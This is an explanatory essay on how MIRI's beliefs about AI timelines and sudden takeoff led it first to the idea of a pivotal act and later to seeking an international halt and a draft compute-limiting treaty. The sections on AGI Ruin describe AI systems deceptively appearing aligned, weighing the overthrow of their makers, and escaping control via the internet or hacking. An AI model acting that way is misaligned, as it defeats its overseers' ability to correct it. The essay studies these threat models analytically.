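# How assumptions about short timelines and sudden AI takeoff shaped MIRI's strategy

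## What did MIRI assume about when and how suddenly superhuman AI would arrive?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000. Until 2023 its main work was technical research on alignment, or getting an AI to pursue what its makers intend. Since then it has put policy and public communication first. Its best-known figures are Eliezer Yudkowsky, a senior researcher who supplied most of its arguments about how AI progress would go, and Nate Soares, its president. In 2025 the two published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is a fair summary of their position on superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all intellectual tasks.

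MIRI has always based its strategy both on the view that superhuman AI would be dangerous and on expectations about how many years remain before it arrives and how much warning people will get.

### Three claims about pace

People often conflate three claims about AI's arrival. The first is about timelines, which are estimates of how many years remain until AI reaches a given level. Someone with short timelines thinks that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, is close. The other two are about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months rather than many years. A discontinuous takeoff jumps well above the earlier trend, so slightly weaker systems give little warning of it. In a continuous takeoff, each system is only somewhat stronger than the last, though the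 takeoff may still be fast.

Any of these can be true without the others. A forum post, *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, argues for a world in which AGI arrives soon and then improves gradually. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report for MIRI, Yudkowsky instead argued for an abrupt takeoff and refused to date it: "I don't know which decade and you don't know either!" His median estimate was forty-five years earlier than that of Carl Shulman, a researcher he compared estimates with, and both gave very wide margins of error.

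A continuous takeoff could also be very fast. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. The growth of a chain reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after twenty-eight minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had reached a k of 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. The growth would still have been continuous, but the operators would have had no time to think.

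If AGI is near, researchers have few years to prepare. A fast takeoff leaves governments and companies little time to react once it begins. A discontinuity removes the chance to practice on weaker systems first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that in a gradual takeoff, people could test AIs slightly below human level, see how they respond and bring governments on board before the situation became desperate. Developers might also use each model to help make the next one safe, which works better when the two are close in capability.

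### Timelines

MIRI's stated range for when superhuman AI might arrive is wide. In *The Problem* (2024), its main public statement of its case, MIRI's staff write that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within the next year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. On a companion page, *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?*, they write that two or five years would not surprise them, but more than twenty would. Neither page gives a probability for any date. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI's governance team, Barnett and Scher (2025) assume only that catastrophically dangerous AI is years to decades away, rather than centuries.

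Yudkowsky and Soares are even more reluctant to give a date. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on their book's website, they describe the date as a "hard call", the kind they do not claim to be able to make. They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have told it that the first bomb would be ready in six years.

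MIRI leans towards ASI arriving soon, but it offers no formal method for forecasting this and doubts that one exists. It reasons mostly from the obstacles that AI has already overcome. Twenty years ago, researchers who thought ASI was distant could point to things computers could not do, such as recognising images, translating, programming or playing Go well. Computers can now do all of these, and what they still lack is hard to name. Tens of thousands of researchers, with tens of billions of dollars behind them, are looking for whatever is missing. Yudkowsky guesses that developers need between zero and two more ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT. MIRI also grants that progress in large language models could stall. It puts little weight on "scaling laws", which relate a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, because nobody knows what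 score on those curves would correspond to human-level intelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares infer from forecasters' errors that the date of superhuman AI's arrival may stay unclear until it is too late for governments to do anything, and that a policy of waiting for clarity will therefore fail. In 2021 the community on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first truly general AI in 2049; a year later its estimate was 2037, and a year after that 2033. Expert forecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares do not infer a date from these errors.

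In 2013, Yudkowsky would not name a decade in which he expected superhuman AI to arrive, but MIRI's later writers would be surprised if it took more than two decades. The argument for a sudden takeoff predates these shorter timelines and does not depend on them.

### The case for a jump

The idea of an "intelligence explosion" predates MIRI. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine better than any person at all such activities could design still better machines, and an explosion would follow. In 2013 Yudkowsky tried to turn this into a question about rates of return. He borrowed k, the multiplication factor in a nuclear reactor, as an illustration rather than proof, and used it for the cognitive ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself.

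If k is below one, the process levels off. For example, if an amount of work w produces an improvement of only log(w), reinvesting the gain yields log(w + log(w)), then log(w + log(w + log(w))), and the sequence quickly settles at a fixed value. If k is slightly above one, AI gradually raises the world economy's growth rate, and people have some chance to adjust. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson. If k is far above one and the reinvestment cycle is short, an AI rewrites its own software or acquires more computers, becomes better at doing both, and repeats the cycle without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

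Yudkowsky's main evidence for the explosive case was human ancestry. If each gain in intelligence were much harder than the one before, natural selection should have needed far longer for the later steps. But it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" and defended a longer one that reaches about the same conclusion. He also contrasted natural selection, which applied pressure from outside at a fairly steady rate, with a self-improving AI, which would supply its own pressure and increase it as it became more intelligent.

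Yudkowsky made that point in words, but it can also be written as an equation. Suppose intelligence I is proportional to c, the total effort put into improving it so far, so that I = ac. If effort comes from outside at a constant rate, c and I both grow linearly with time. If the effort per unit of time instead equals the intelligence available, then dc/dt = ac and growth is exponential. If, in that second case, returns are slightly better than linear, so that I = ac^p with p greater than 1, the solution reaches infinity in a finite time. In practice, this means that growth accelerates until it meets some physical limit.

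Yudkowsky therefore expected any given AI either to be stuck without human help or to break through, with only a narrow range in between where it would progress steadily on its own. He was much less definite about how long AI would take to get from the start of sustained self-improvement to superintelligence, which might be months or years, or days or seconds. Barnett and Scher also allow a wide range. They assume that AI will go from about human level to superhuman in less than a decade, and perhaps much faster, so a nine-year takeoff would fit their assumption without being fast in the usual sense. Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Probably" to the question of whether AI will cross a critical threshold at all, in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page of their book's website.

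The best-known form of the argument is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, from June 2022. It lists forty-three points after three preliminary remarks numbered −3 to −1. Points 1 to 9 argue that people have to solve alignment for a really dangerous AI and that easier substitutes fail. They include the demand for a "pivotal act", an action that drastically improves humanity's odds. Points 10 to 36 cover technical obstacles, and points 37 to 43 cover the failings of the AI safety field. Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success, since he would accept an AI that carried out some decisive task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He counts alignment as solved if anyone survives.

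Point 1 is about AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go by playing against itself, with no human games to study. Within about a day it had passed everything humans had learned about the game, and it did not stall at human level for lack of teachers. Yudkowsky expects that AGI won't stall there either. He accepts that there are limits to how much any mind can learn from a given amount of evidence (one bit of new information can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by their probability), but he thinks these limits are far above human performance. MIRI gives a similar example, the earlier program AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing to beating every human in three days. MIRI also gives some physical reasons to expect no ceiling at human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. An AI can be given ten times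 the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited the growth of the human brain.

Go is a narrow game, and the only precedent for general intelligence is human evolution, which Yudkowsky discusses in point 15. Natural selection "trained" human ancestors on a single measure, the number of surviving descendants and relatives who carried their genes. Human behaviour served that measure well enough for a long time, even after farming began. Yudkowsky places farming about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans, which was itself very quick by evolutionary standards. The link broke late and suddenly, when people had contraception, far more advanced technology and a culture that shaped them faster than their genes could. Many of the conditions that had tied human wants to reproduction failed at about the same time. Yudkowsky expects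 readers to object that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts an AI's internal numbers during training, differs from natural selection. He replies that human evolution is the only observed case in which an outer optimisation process produced a general intelligence, and that it went wrong shortly before that intelligence became dangerous.

Points 21 and 22 explain why an AI's abilities would improve much faster than its aims. There is roughly one right answer about what the world is like. An AI with a false belief makes bad predictions, training penalises them, and the correction fits with everything else the AI has learned. Yudkowsky also thinks that all powerful thinking relies on a fairly simple core structure, which is why brains that evolved on the savannah could get people to the Moon. Once training finds that structure, the AI also becomes competent at problems the training never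 covered.

He sees nothing comparable for goals. He argues that many different sets of goals are stable and self-consistent, and that alignment has no simple core for training to find. An AI's aims could also match its makers' wishes in every situation tested but differ elsewhere, and experience of the world wouldn't correct them, because the AI's predictions could still be perfectly accurate. He concludes, "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

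### The first critical try

People can learn from an AI's errors as long as it is too weak to kill them. Point 3 of *AGI Ruin* is about the "first critical try", the first time an AI able to kill everyone runs. After that, nobody can correct a mistake. Yudkowsky lists several ways an AI could be that dangerous. It might have both the skill and the permission to build nanotechnology, machinery on the scale of molecules. Without permission, it might get onto the internet and pay a human to mix the ingredients. It might break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, or be so good at managing people that any two-way contact with them would be enough.

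Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger to this one condition. He thinks alignment is possible in principle and expects that ordinary science would solve it, given a hundred years and unlimited retries. He imagines that a textbook from a century in the future, full of the simple methods that proved reliable, would let people build an aligned superintelligence in about six months.

Developers train an AI by scoring its outputs and adjusting it accordingly. According to point 10, they cannot do this with outputs that kill the people scoring them. They have to train the AI where its failures are harmless and hope that its good behaviour carries over to conditions it has never met, a change that machine-learning researchers call a distributional shift. Yudkowsky and Soares have since put this in terms of Before and After. They write that developers must align an AI before it could kill them,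 and that the alignment must then hold after it could, in a passage from their book's online supplement quoted in a comment on *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The last harmless AI is a reasonable guide to the first dangerous one when each AI is only slightly stronger than its predecessor, though people dispute how good a guide it is. After a large jump, it is a poor guide. Point 12 is that a much more intelligent system has actions open to it that a weaker one lacked, and probably new ways of thinking. Some problems will not have appeared at the safe level, and others will return after developers thought they had fixed them.

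Yudkowsky's example in point 13 is deception. At some level of ability, an AI can deliberately look better aligned than it is. Nobody knows how early this problem arises relative to others, so he supposes it falls in the middle. About half of superintelligence's alignment problems would then first arise in systems that can already hide them. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in the laboratory, but to succeed they would have to foresee every dangerous problem, reproduce each one in a weaker system, and find solutions that still hold in the stronger one.

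Point 14 describes a problem that researchers may not be able to handle this way at all. An AI cannot seriously consider overthrowing its makers until it has a real chance of succeeding and knows that it does. Researchers can simulate that choice for a weaker AI and train it to choose well, but Yudkowsky expects the result to be a local patch that would almost certainly break in a superintelligence thinking very different thoughts.

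Yudkowsky expects many of these failures to happen at nearly the same time, whereas developers might cope with them one at a time. He reasons that a sharp gain in capability would upset many of the conditions that earlier safeguards depended on, much as technology and culture did for human reproduction. The developers' working methods could fail at the same point, since they would have been practised only on systems that could not fully escape the developers' control.

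## Why did these assumptions lead to the idea of a pivotal act?

If AI jumps from harmless to lethal, the first developer to build lethal AI briefly has a power that nobody else has. MIRI expected others to catch up soon and at least one of them to be careless. The first developer therefore had to be careful and also use its lead to stop everyone else from building it. MIRI calls an action that would do this a pivotal act.

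### What counts as pivotal

Yudkowsky defined the term in *Pivotal act*, an article on Arbital, a website where he was writing background reading on alignment. The current version defines a pivotal act as one that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky calls the term "guarded", meaning that he asks people not to stretch its meaning.

Yudkowsky was worried about how people would argue for their own projects. If a donor who fears extinction offers grants for "AI safety", applicants will want to write papers they know they can finish, perhaps one on self-driving lorries putting truckers out of work. They can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries race to build AI. Each link may hold, but truckers' jobs are only one of many influences on growth and peace, so the effect on humanity's survival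 is tiny. He wanted a term for acts whose effect is direct and very large.

Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are bad ones. An act that raised the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. An act that improved humanity's chances from 50% to 51% would be well worth doing, but he would not call it pivotal. He doesn't count curing cancer as pivotal either, and he considers even a world government with strong monitoring of dangerous technologies only a borderline case. His examples of pivotal acts include making some people much smarter than anyone alive today and preventing every hostile superintelligence from arising.

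According to Raemon's *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022), the article dates from 2015, but the term spread only after 2020, especially once MIRI published a series of debates in 2021. "Pivotal" originally covered catastrophes as well as successes. That made it awkward to ask which pivotal act was easiest, because destroying the world looks far easier than saving it. In late 2021, Yudkowsky agreed to a revision of the article that limited the term to good events.

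Raemon complains that people stretch the term "pivotal act" to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. In the discussion under Raemon's post, Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, allows that a delay can count if it comes with a plan for using the time. A six-year delay is enough for someone with a plan that works in six years. Bensinger prefers acts that would hold off the danger for as long as necessary, because plans to do something very new by a fixed date often fail.

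The article's most detailed example begins with an AI that can build nanotechnology but that its makers have restricted from modelling human minds in much detail. The makers have it build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. They then copy fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. In one month, each copy gets about 830 years of thought, and the fifty together get more than 41,000 years. If the nearest rival is six months behind, each copy has 5,000 years to work before the rival catches up.

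The copies would still have to solve alignment, and they might fail. Yudkowsky counts the act as pivotal because the same fifty people would otherwise be racing the rest of the world at ordinary speed, with little time to check their work. A common objection is that technology advanced enough to run human minds on computers could do much more, so anyone who had it would already have AI well beyond human level.

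A pivotal act was supposed to make alignment easier. In point 24 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky distinguishes two approaches to building a safe superintelligence. Developers could try to give it exactly the values that humanity would hold on reflection and let it run the future, which he thinks is far too complicated for a first try. Or they could build an AI that doesn't fully share those values but accepts correction. He considers this second approach somewhat less hopeless, and it fits a pivotal act because the AI has to do only one job safely. Its developers should choose the job that needs the least intelligence but would still be enough.

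### The argument from rivals catching up

Points 4 to 7 of *AGI Ruin* contain the case that some developer has to carry out such an act. It has five steps:

1. One developer, or a handful, will be the first to have an AI able to destroy the world, and the lead will be short.
2. Others will reach the same capability within months or a few years, and one of them will run an AI that kills everyone.
3. A safe but weak AI in the leader's hands does not stop them.
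4. The leader must therefore use a strong AI to stop them.
5. No act is both powerful enough to stop them and modest enough for a weak, harmless AI to carry out.

If all five hold, somebody has to align a dangerous AI and get it right on the first critical try.

Yudkowsky supports the first two premises by pointing out that the necessary chips are everywhere and that researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms, so weaker and weaker groups become able to build AGI with less and less computing power. If all the big developers held back together, they would only postpone the deadline. To remove it, the whole world would have to stop all progress in both hardware and software, which is close to the objective that MIRI (2024) later adopted. Yudkowsky puts the leader's head start at six months in some places and at one, two or three years in others, and doesn't derive any of these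 figures. They matter because a leader with a ten-year head start would be under much less pressure to act.

His example for premise 3 is a sponge, which is perfectly safe, but making one does not prevent a careless competitor from destroying the world six months later. He thinks many proposals for safe AI fail in the same way, because they restrict the AI to tasks that would not stop the competitor.

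Premise 5 is the claim that there are no "pivotal weak acts", meaning that no AI weak enough to be safe for that reason alone could carry out a pivotal act. If people could already carry out such an act themselves, they wouldn't need to wait for AI. If they can't, it is because they face opponents about as capable as they are, and they need a system that can work out what they could not. Yudkowsky thinks such a system is too capable for weakness to keep it safe. He also doesn't expect developers to be able to confine it to the one useful task, since the best methods for solving problems carry over to other problems. For example, an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones. He compares a running AGI of this kind to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while its designers' precautions keep working.

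Part of his evidence is that people have looked for a weak act that would be enough, and nobody has named one. This is suggestive, but a small community's failure to find such an act doesn't show that none exists. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expects a gradual takeoff, also objects that useful help from AI would arrive bit by bit.

Yudkowsky illustrates how much power a pivotal act needs with the example "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models. He says he does not advocate doing this, and calls the example "a mild overestimate". An AI doing it would have to work all over the world in very complicated surroundings, which would make it needlessly hard to align. He chose an example he could honestly disown because he expects the public to find every real candidate unacceptable. In an earlier discussion, he mentioned the least difficult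 act he could see but did not name it there.

Yudkowsky also uses the phrase to test proposed alignment methods. He asks whether a method would work on an AI able to shut down every GPU in the world, and finds that either the AI in the proposal is too weak to do that or the method no longer makes it safe. For example, he thinks having GPT-4 improve public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter would be "cool" but wouldn't stop anyone from building a lethal AI.

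### No rehearsal and no check

Yudkowsky argues that a pivotal act can't be made safer by practising it or by having someone check the plan, as engineers usually do with dangerous operations. Current AI systems learn from enormous numbers of attempts, but point 11 of *AGI Ruin* argues that a million failed attempts at a task as hard as a pivotal act would be too dangerous. Nobody could make even a thousand attempts at shutting down the world's GPUs, because people would notice. The AI would have to learn on safe tasks it could attempt many times, and both its skill and its good behaviour would then have to carry over to the real task.

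According to point 30, people can't use their own knowledge to check everything the AI's plan would do. The leader needs the AI because it knows something people don't, at the very least that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want. If people could trace all the effects of those actions themselves, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field and of no use for this task.

*Pivotal act* also considers mathematics as a possible exception, since a computer can check a proof that no person could have found. Yudkowsky imagines an AI locked up so tightly that people learn from it only whether certain theorems, chosen beforehand, are provable. He thinks people could safely trust its answers, but he sees no theorem whose proof would save the world. If someone found a way to save the world with such an AI, he writes, MIRI would make these machines a research priority.

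### Critch's objections

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch published two essays against planning for a pivotal act. He agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause extinction, that some project will probably build a lethal AGI if the world allows it, and that no weak pivotal act exists. But he rejects premise 4, that the leading project has to be the one to stop the others. He argues that a company will probably develop other surprising AI abilities on the way to AGI, and can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. Critch does want humanity to have some emergency means of disabling the hardware behind a runaway AI, but he doesn't want AI developers to plan it. His alternative requires some warning before AGI arrives, so it is weaker if the jump to AGI is sudden.

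Critch's other objection concerns the years before the act, when a laboratory is only planning it. The laboratory would have to hire people willing to shut down competitors by force. He expects such a team to distrust other institutions, to get along badly as it grows, and to feel pressure to use its technology before anyone can stop it. Its chief executive would have to wonder whether an employee might leave with the AI and use it to serve their own idea of the greater good. Staff also change jobs, so competitors would hear of the plan, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and race harder. Even if all five premises are true, a laboratory that acted on them could therefore make extinction more likely.

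He prefers a "pivotal process", in which many states and companies each make part of the change. He thinks this is safer because it doesn't alter the whole world at once, and more practical because no single organisation alarms everyone else. He doesn't predict that it will succeed.

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai raises the related worry that a small team carrying out MIRI's own earlier plan to build a world-changing AI could easily miss hidden traps. Dai thinks many of the old arguments against that plan apply equally to today's developers, and that they are little known because MIRI and its supporters spent years arguing against them.

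The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that Critch had listed the drawbacks of relying on a single developer's act without comparing that plan with relying on governments. Governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, despite plenty of proposals for a ban and frightening demonstrations. Wentworth saw no reason to expect better of them with AI, where the dangers are harder to see and the profits much larger. He thought that aiming for a single developer's act was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even allowing for the hostility it would provoke. In a later review he partly conceded the point, because governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI research over the previous year.

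Yudkowsky replied that Critch's plan sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. Critch had imagined a worldwide network that would shut down any equipment running a rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked who would control it, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He also promised to change how he talks about pivotal acts if Critch could get the emergency measures built.

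Bensinger objected to treating pivotal acts as villainous, though he had no objection to discussing pivotal processes. He argued that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should want people to be able to discuss it. He also distinguished a project that is unlikely to cause a disaster from one that is unlikely to be followed by a disaster. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, US regulators held up tests for the virus, which reduced the risk of harm from bad tests but caused a shortage that did far more harm. Similarly, extra steps that slow down the most careful AI project might only let a careless one take the lead.

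Bensinger rejects some critics' view that a pivotal act is a last desperate gamble that appeals only to people who already expect to lose. He thinks good outcomes depend on getting several specific things right, and compares a pivotal act to the one key that fits a particular lock. The comparison works only for someone who already accepts the five premises, and MIRI has never shown that anyone has a pivotal act that would work.

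The researcher Jan Kulveit would drop the concept of a pivotal act. In the discussion under Raemon's post, he argues that it divides actions into pivotal and useless ones when most lie in between, and that it encourages people to look for heroic deeds. A nuclear power plant is safe mainly because its designers add many layers of defence, although a heroic fire crew might occasionally save one. Kulveit objects to the step from premise 3 to premise 4. Even if a weak AI can't stop the rivals by itself, many small improvements may add up, so a single huge act isn't necessarily required. Bensinger answers that AGI is new in history, and that we can't tell from a general rule about complex systems which cases will be exceptions to it. In another exchange, each gave the other's approach about a 2–5% chance of being what saves the world.

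### Would it buy enough time?

An act that stopped every rival could still fail if its effect didn't last. The team responsible would have made an enemy of every government, and countries could seize its AI or rebuild what they had lost. To prevent this, the AI might have to be able to defeat the world's armies, and its owners might have to govern. It is hard to see how such an AI would be much easier to align than the all-purpose superintelligence that the pivotal act was meant to postpone. This argument attacks premise 4, because stopping rivals only briefly doesn't really stop them. Yudkowsky grants part of the argument. He counts the political problem as part of the difficulty of any pivotal act and has admitted that he doesn't know how to solve it, though he thinks it looks less impossible than alignment. He also doubted that the owners of the big AI laboratories, or their governments,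 would knowingly go along with such an act.

The pressure to act quickly could also come from inside the group. In *Shutting down all competing AI projects*, Thomas Cederborg (2024) supposes that a limited AI has uploaded a team of artificially enhanced researchers, removed every outside threat and given them unlimited time. The newest and most capable members then discover that their enhancement has changed their values. If the others find out, they will vote these new members out of power. This gives the new members a reason to persuade everyone to launch a final, all-powerful AI quickly, before anyone has properly examined its intended goal.

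In Cederborg's second, more ordinary case, an electorate controls the limited AI and needs a two-thirds majority to launch the final one. The majority sees its share of the vote shrinking each year, so it launches while it still can. The flaw in a bad goal can go unnoticed for years. Yudkowsky once proposed that an AI should work out what humanity would want if it were wiser, and one version of the proposal turned out to give extra influence to people who enjoy hurting others.

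Cederborg disputes none of the five premises, but he rejects the plan's further assumption that the winners will use the time they gain once their rivals have stopped. Wentworth objected that an act that doesn't provide ample time is by definition not pivotal. Another commenter replied with the example of the fifty uploaded researchers, which Arbital counts as a pivotal act because they greatly improve the odds, even though nothing in the example guarantees that they will take the centuries available to them.

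## Why did MIRI turn from alignment research to seeking an international halt?

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post titled *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. He conceded that MIRI had not solved alignment and predicted that nobody else would solve it in time. He wrote that humanity was not going to survive, so people should help it die with slightly more dignity.

Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, calls the post "ostensibly" an April Fools' joke. But a forum user called landfish took most of it seriously in a reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, because Yudkowsky had said the same things in MIRI's debates in late 2021. Soares had already admitted in December 2020 that the research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI had been looking for a better plan ever since.

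### Dignity as log odds

Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, where the odds are the chance that humanity survives divided by the chance that it doesn't. He uses base-2 logarithms, so a project that doubles the odds adds one bit of dignity. A project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% moves the odds from 1:999 to about 2:999, and one that raises it from 50% to 67% moves them from 1:1 to about 2:1. Both add one bit, although the first raises the chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point and the second by nearly seventeen points.

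Yudkowsky counts in log odds because he pictures humanity's chances as an S-shaped curve, which is almost flat at the bottom. People working there see no progress, because doubling a tiny chance still leaves it tiny. On a log-odds scale the curve is a straight line, so they can see progress. From any given starting point, whatever raises the log odds also raises the probability, so the rule doesn't change which plan is best, but it gives people a reason to keep working on plans that almost certainly won't be enough. Ten one-bit projects would raise a 0.1% chance to about 50%. Yudkowsky grants that enough dignity could add up to survival, but he expected only a few more bits, followed by more bad news.

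Someone facing such odds might pick a long shot and act as if it will work, since everyone dies if it doesn't. Yudkowsky thinks people who reason this way rarely stop at one convenient assumption. If they make three independent ones, each with a one-in-ten chance of being true, they are planning for a world with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real, and they usually haven't kept count. He expects that if humanity survives, it will be because something unexpectedly went right and people who had stayed realistic were ready to use it. Desperate schemes take resources from those people. They also tend to do harm, because their inventors dismiss every objection by saying the alternative is death.

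For similar reasons, he rejects lying to keep people calm or to win supporters. If good people lied whenever the stakes seemed high enough, nobody could rely on their word, and they couldn't coordinate even with one another. He compares people who miss such effects to someone who thinks robbing a bank to help the poor is good because they count only the money the poor receive.

landfish agrees with Yudkowsky's strategy but finds the name depressing. In the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, a player who is losing badly works out which cards could still turn the game around, called "outs", and plans for drawing one of them. This keeps the player's mind on winning, whereas "dying with dignity" suggests a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. Several commenters saw a danger in the comparison. A *Magic* player can know what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways in which AI might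 turn out well. People who took the outs they could think of for the only ones might ruin others, or talk themselves into something extreme. landfish was more worried that people would stop trying to make plans at all, and mentioned a leading alignment researcher who had lost motivation after hearing so often from Yudkowsky that every plan would fail.

### From exception to objective

In 2022 Yudkowsky did not treat an international halt as a promising way to avoid catastrophe. He wrote in the April post that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later. In June, point 4 of *AGI Ruin* allowed one exception, a worldwide stop to progress in hardware and software.

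MIRI later made that exception, a worldwide halt, its objective. It still thinks restraint by the leaders alone is not enough, but it now thinks a worldwide halt is worth attempting. Until 2023, it had thought a halt so difficult that it put more hope in plans that relied on an aligned AI, such as a pivotal act.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and its successor GPT-4 changed MIRI's estimates of how close AGI was. Some of its staff had not expected systems this capable, and began to think that developers might need few or no further algorithmic advances to build an AGI able to destroy the world. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate for the arrival of AGI was nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, but one researcher had answered 52. Alignment research therefore looked even less likely to finish in time.

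The same products made the public pay attention. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article for TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted a cap on the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, to be lowered as algorithms improved. He also wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The article was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week, and MIRI was surprised to find that many people with no background in AI responded quite sensibly. Later that year the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When MIRI's Malo Bourgon attended a forum on AI in the US Senate, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened it by asking the guests how likely they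 thought doomsday was.

In January 2024 Bourgon, by then MIRI's chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Bourgon said MIRI's policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to succeed. One staff member disagreed, arguing that MIRI was still best at research and that technical work on safety standards would do more to persuade regulators and laboratories than philosophical arguments addressed to the public.

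MIRI wants the halt to last until people understand AI far better, but it does not expect today's researchers to reach that understanding unaided. Yudkowsky and Soares think people should first find ways to make humans more intelligent, perhaps by running scanned brains as software, and leave alignment to the enhanced researchers. This is close to the Arbital example of the fifty uploaded researchers, except that governments would provide the time. When Bourgon announced the strategy, one reader objected that such technology was many decades away. If so, a halt of only a few years would achieve little.

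In May 2024 MIRI said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, worldwide. It doubts that ordinary lobbying could achieve this, because legislators compromise and would weaken a ban until it no longer worked. It wants legislators to understand that building misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic, but it declined, partly because many other organisations were already taking the careful approach, and because it thought audiences could tell when someone was managing them. In declining, MIRI applied Yudkowsky's 2022 rule against deception to its publicity campaign.

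MIRI also chose not to build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities. It welcomes other people's demonstrations of milder abilities, but thinks that by the time anyone can demonstrate the worst ones, it will be too late. In the meantime, it asks governments and laboratories for an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous AI development if they later decide to.

### The draft agreement

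In November 2025 MIRI's governance team published the text of a possible treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty centres on the United States and China. The team estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce a halt elsewhere, another developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. MIRI's staff thus argue for a treaty from the same short lead over rivals that MIRI once used to argue for a pivotal act. The two governments would run an executive council, admit other powerful states as needed, and attract the rest with offers of security and access to AI infrastructure. Countries that refused could face sanctions.

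The treaty limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into a model:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring needed |

The upper limit is below the amount of compute used to train some models already public in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous AI, so Scher and colleagues would rather set the limit too low than too high.

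Enforcing the halt would depend on monitoring chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored site. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips by tracing supply chains, checking electricity use and following up tips from whistleblowers. At monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

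Under this rule, a small group could do training that legally requires monitoring without owning enough chips to attract inspectors. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training. At half that speed, sixteen of them would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, but only about two weeks to reach 10^22. This gap matters little as long as a model trained with 10^22 FLOP is weak.

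Better algorithms would make such models stronger. If each year they cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third, a model that now takes 10^24 FLOP would need a hundredth of that after about 4.2 years (3^4.2 ≈ 100), which would put it below the monitoring threshold. Anyone could then train the equivalent of today's prohibited model without approval, and sixteen unmonitored chips could do it in two weeks. If the computing needed fell tenfold a year, the model would fall below the threshold in only two years. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips.

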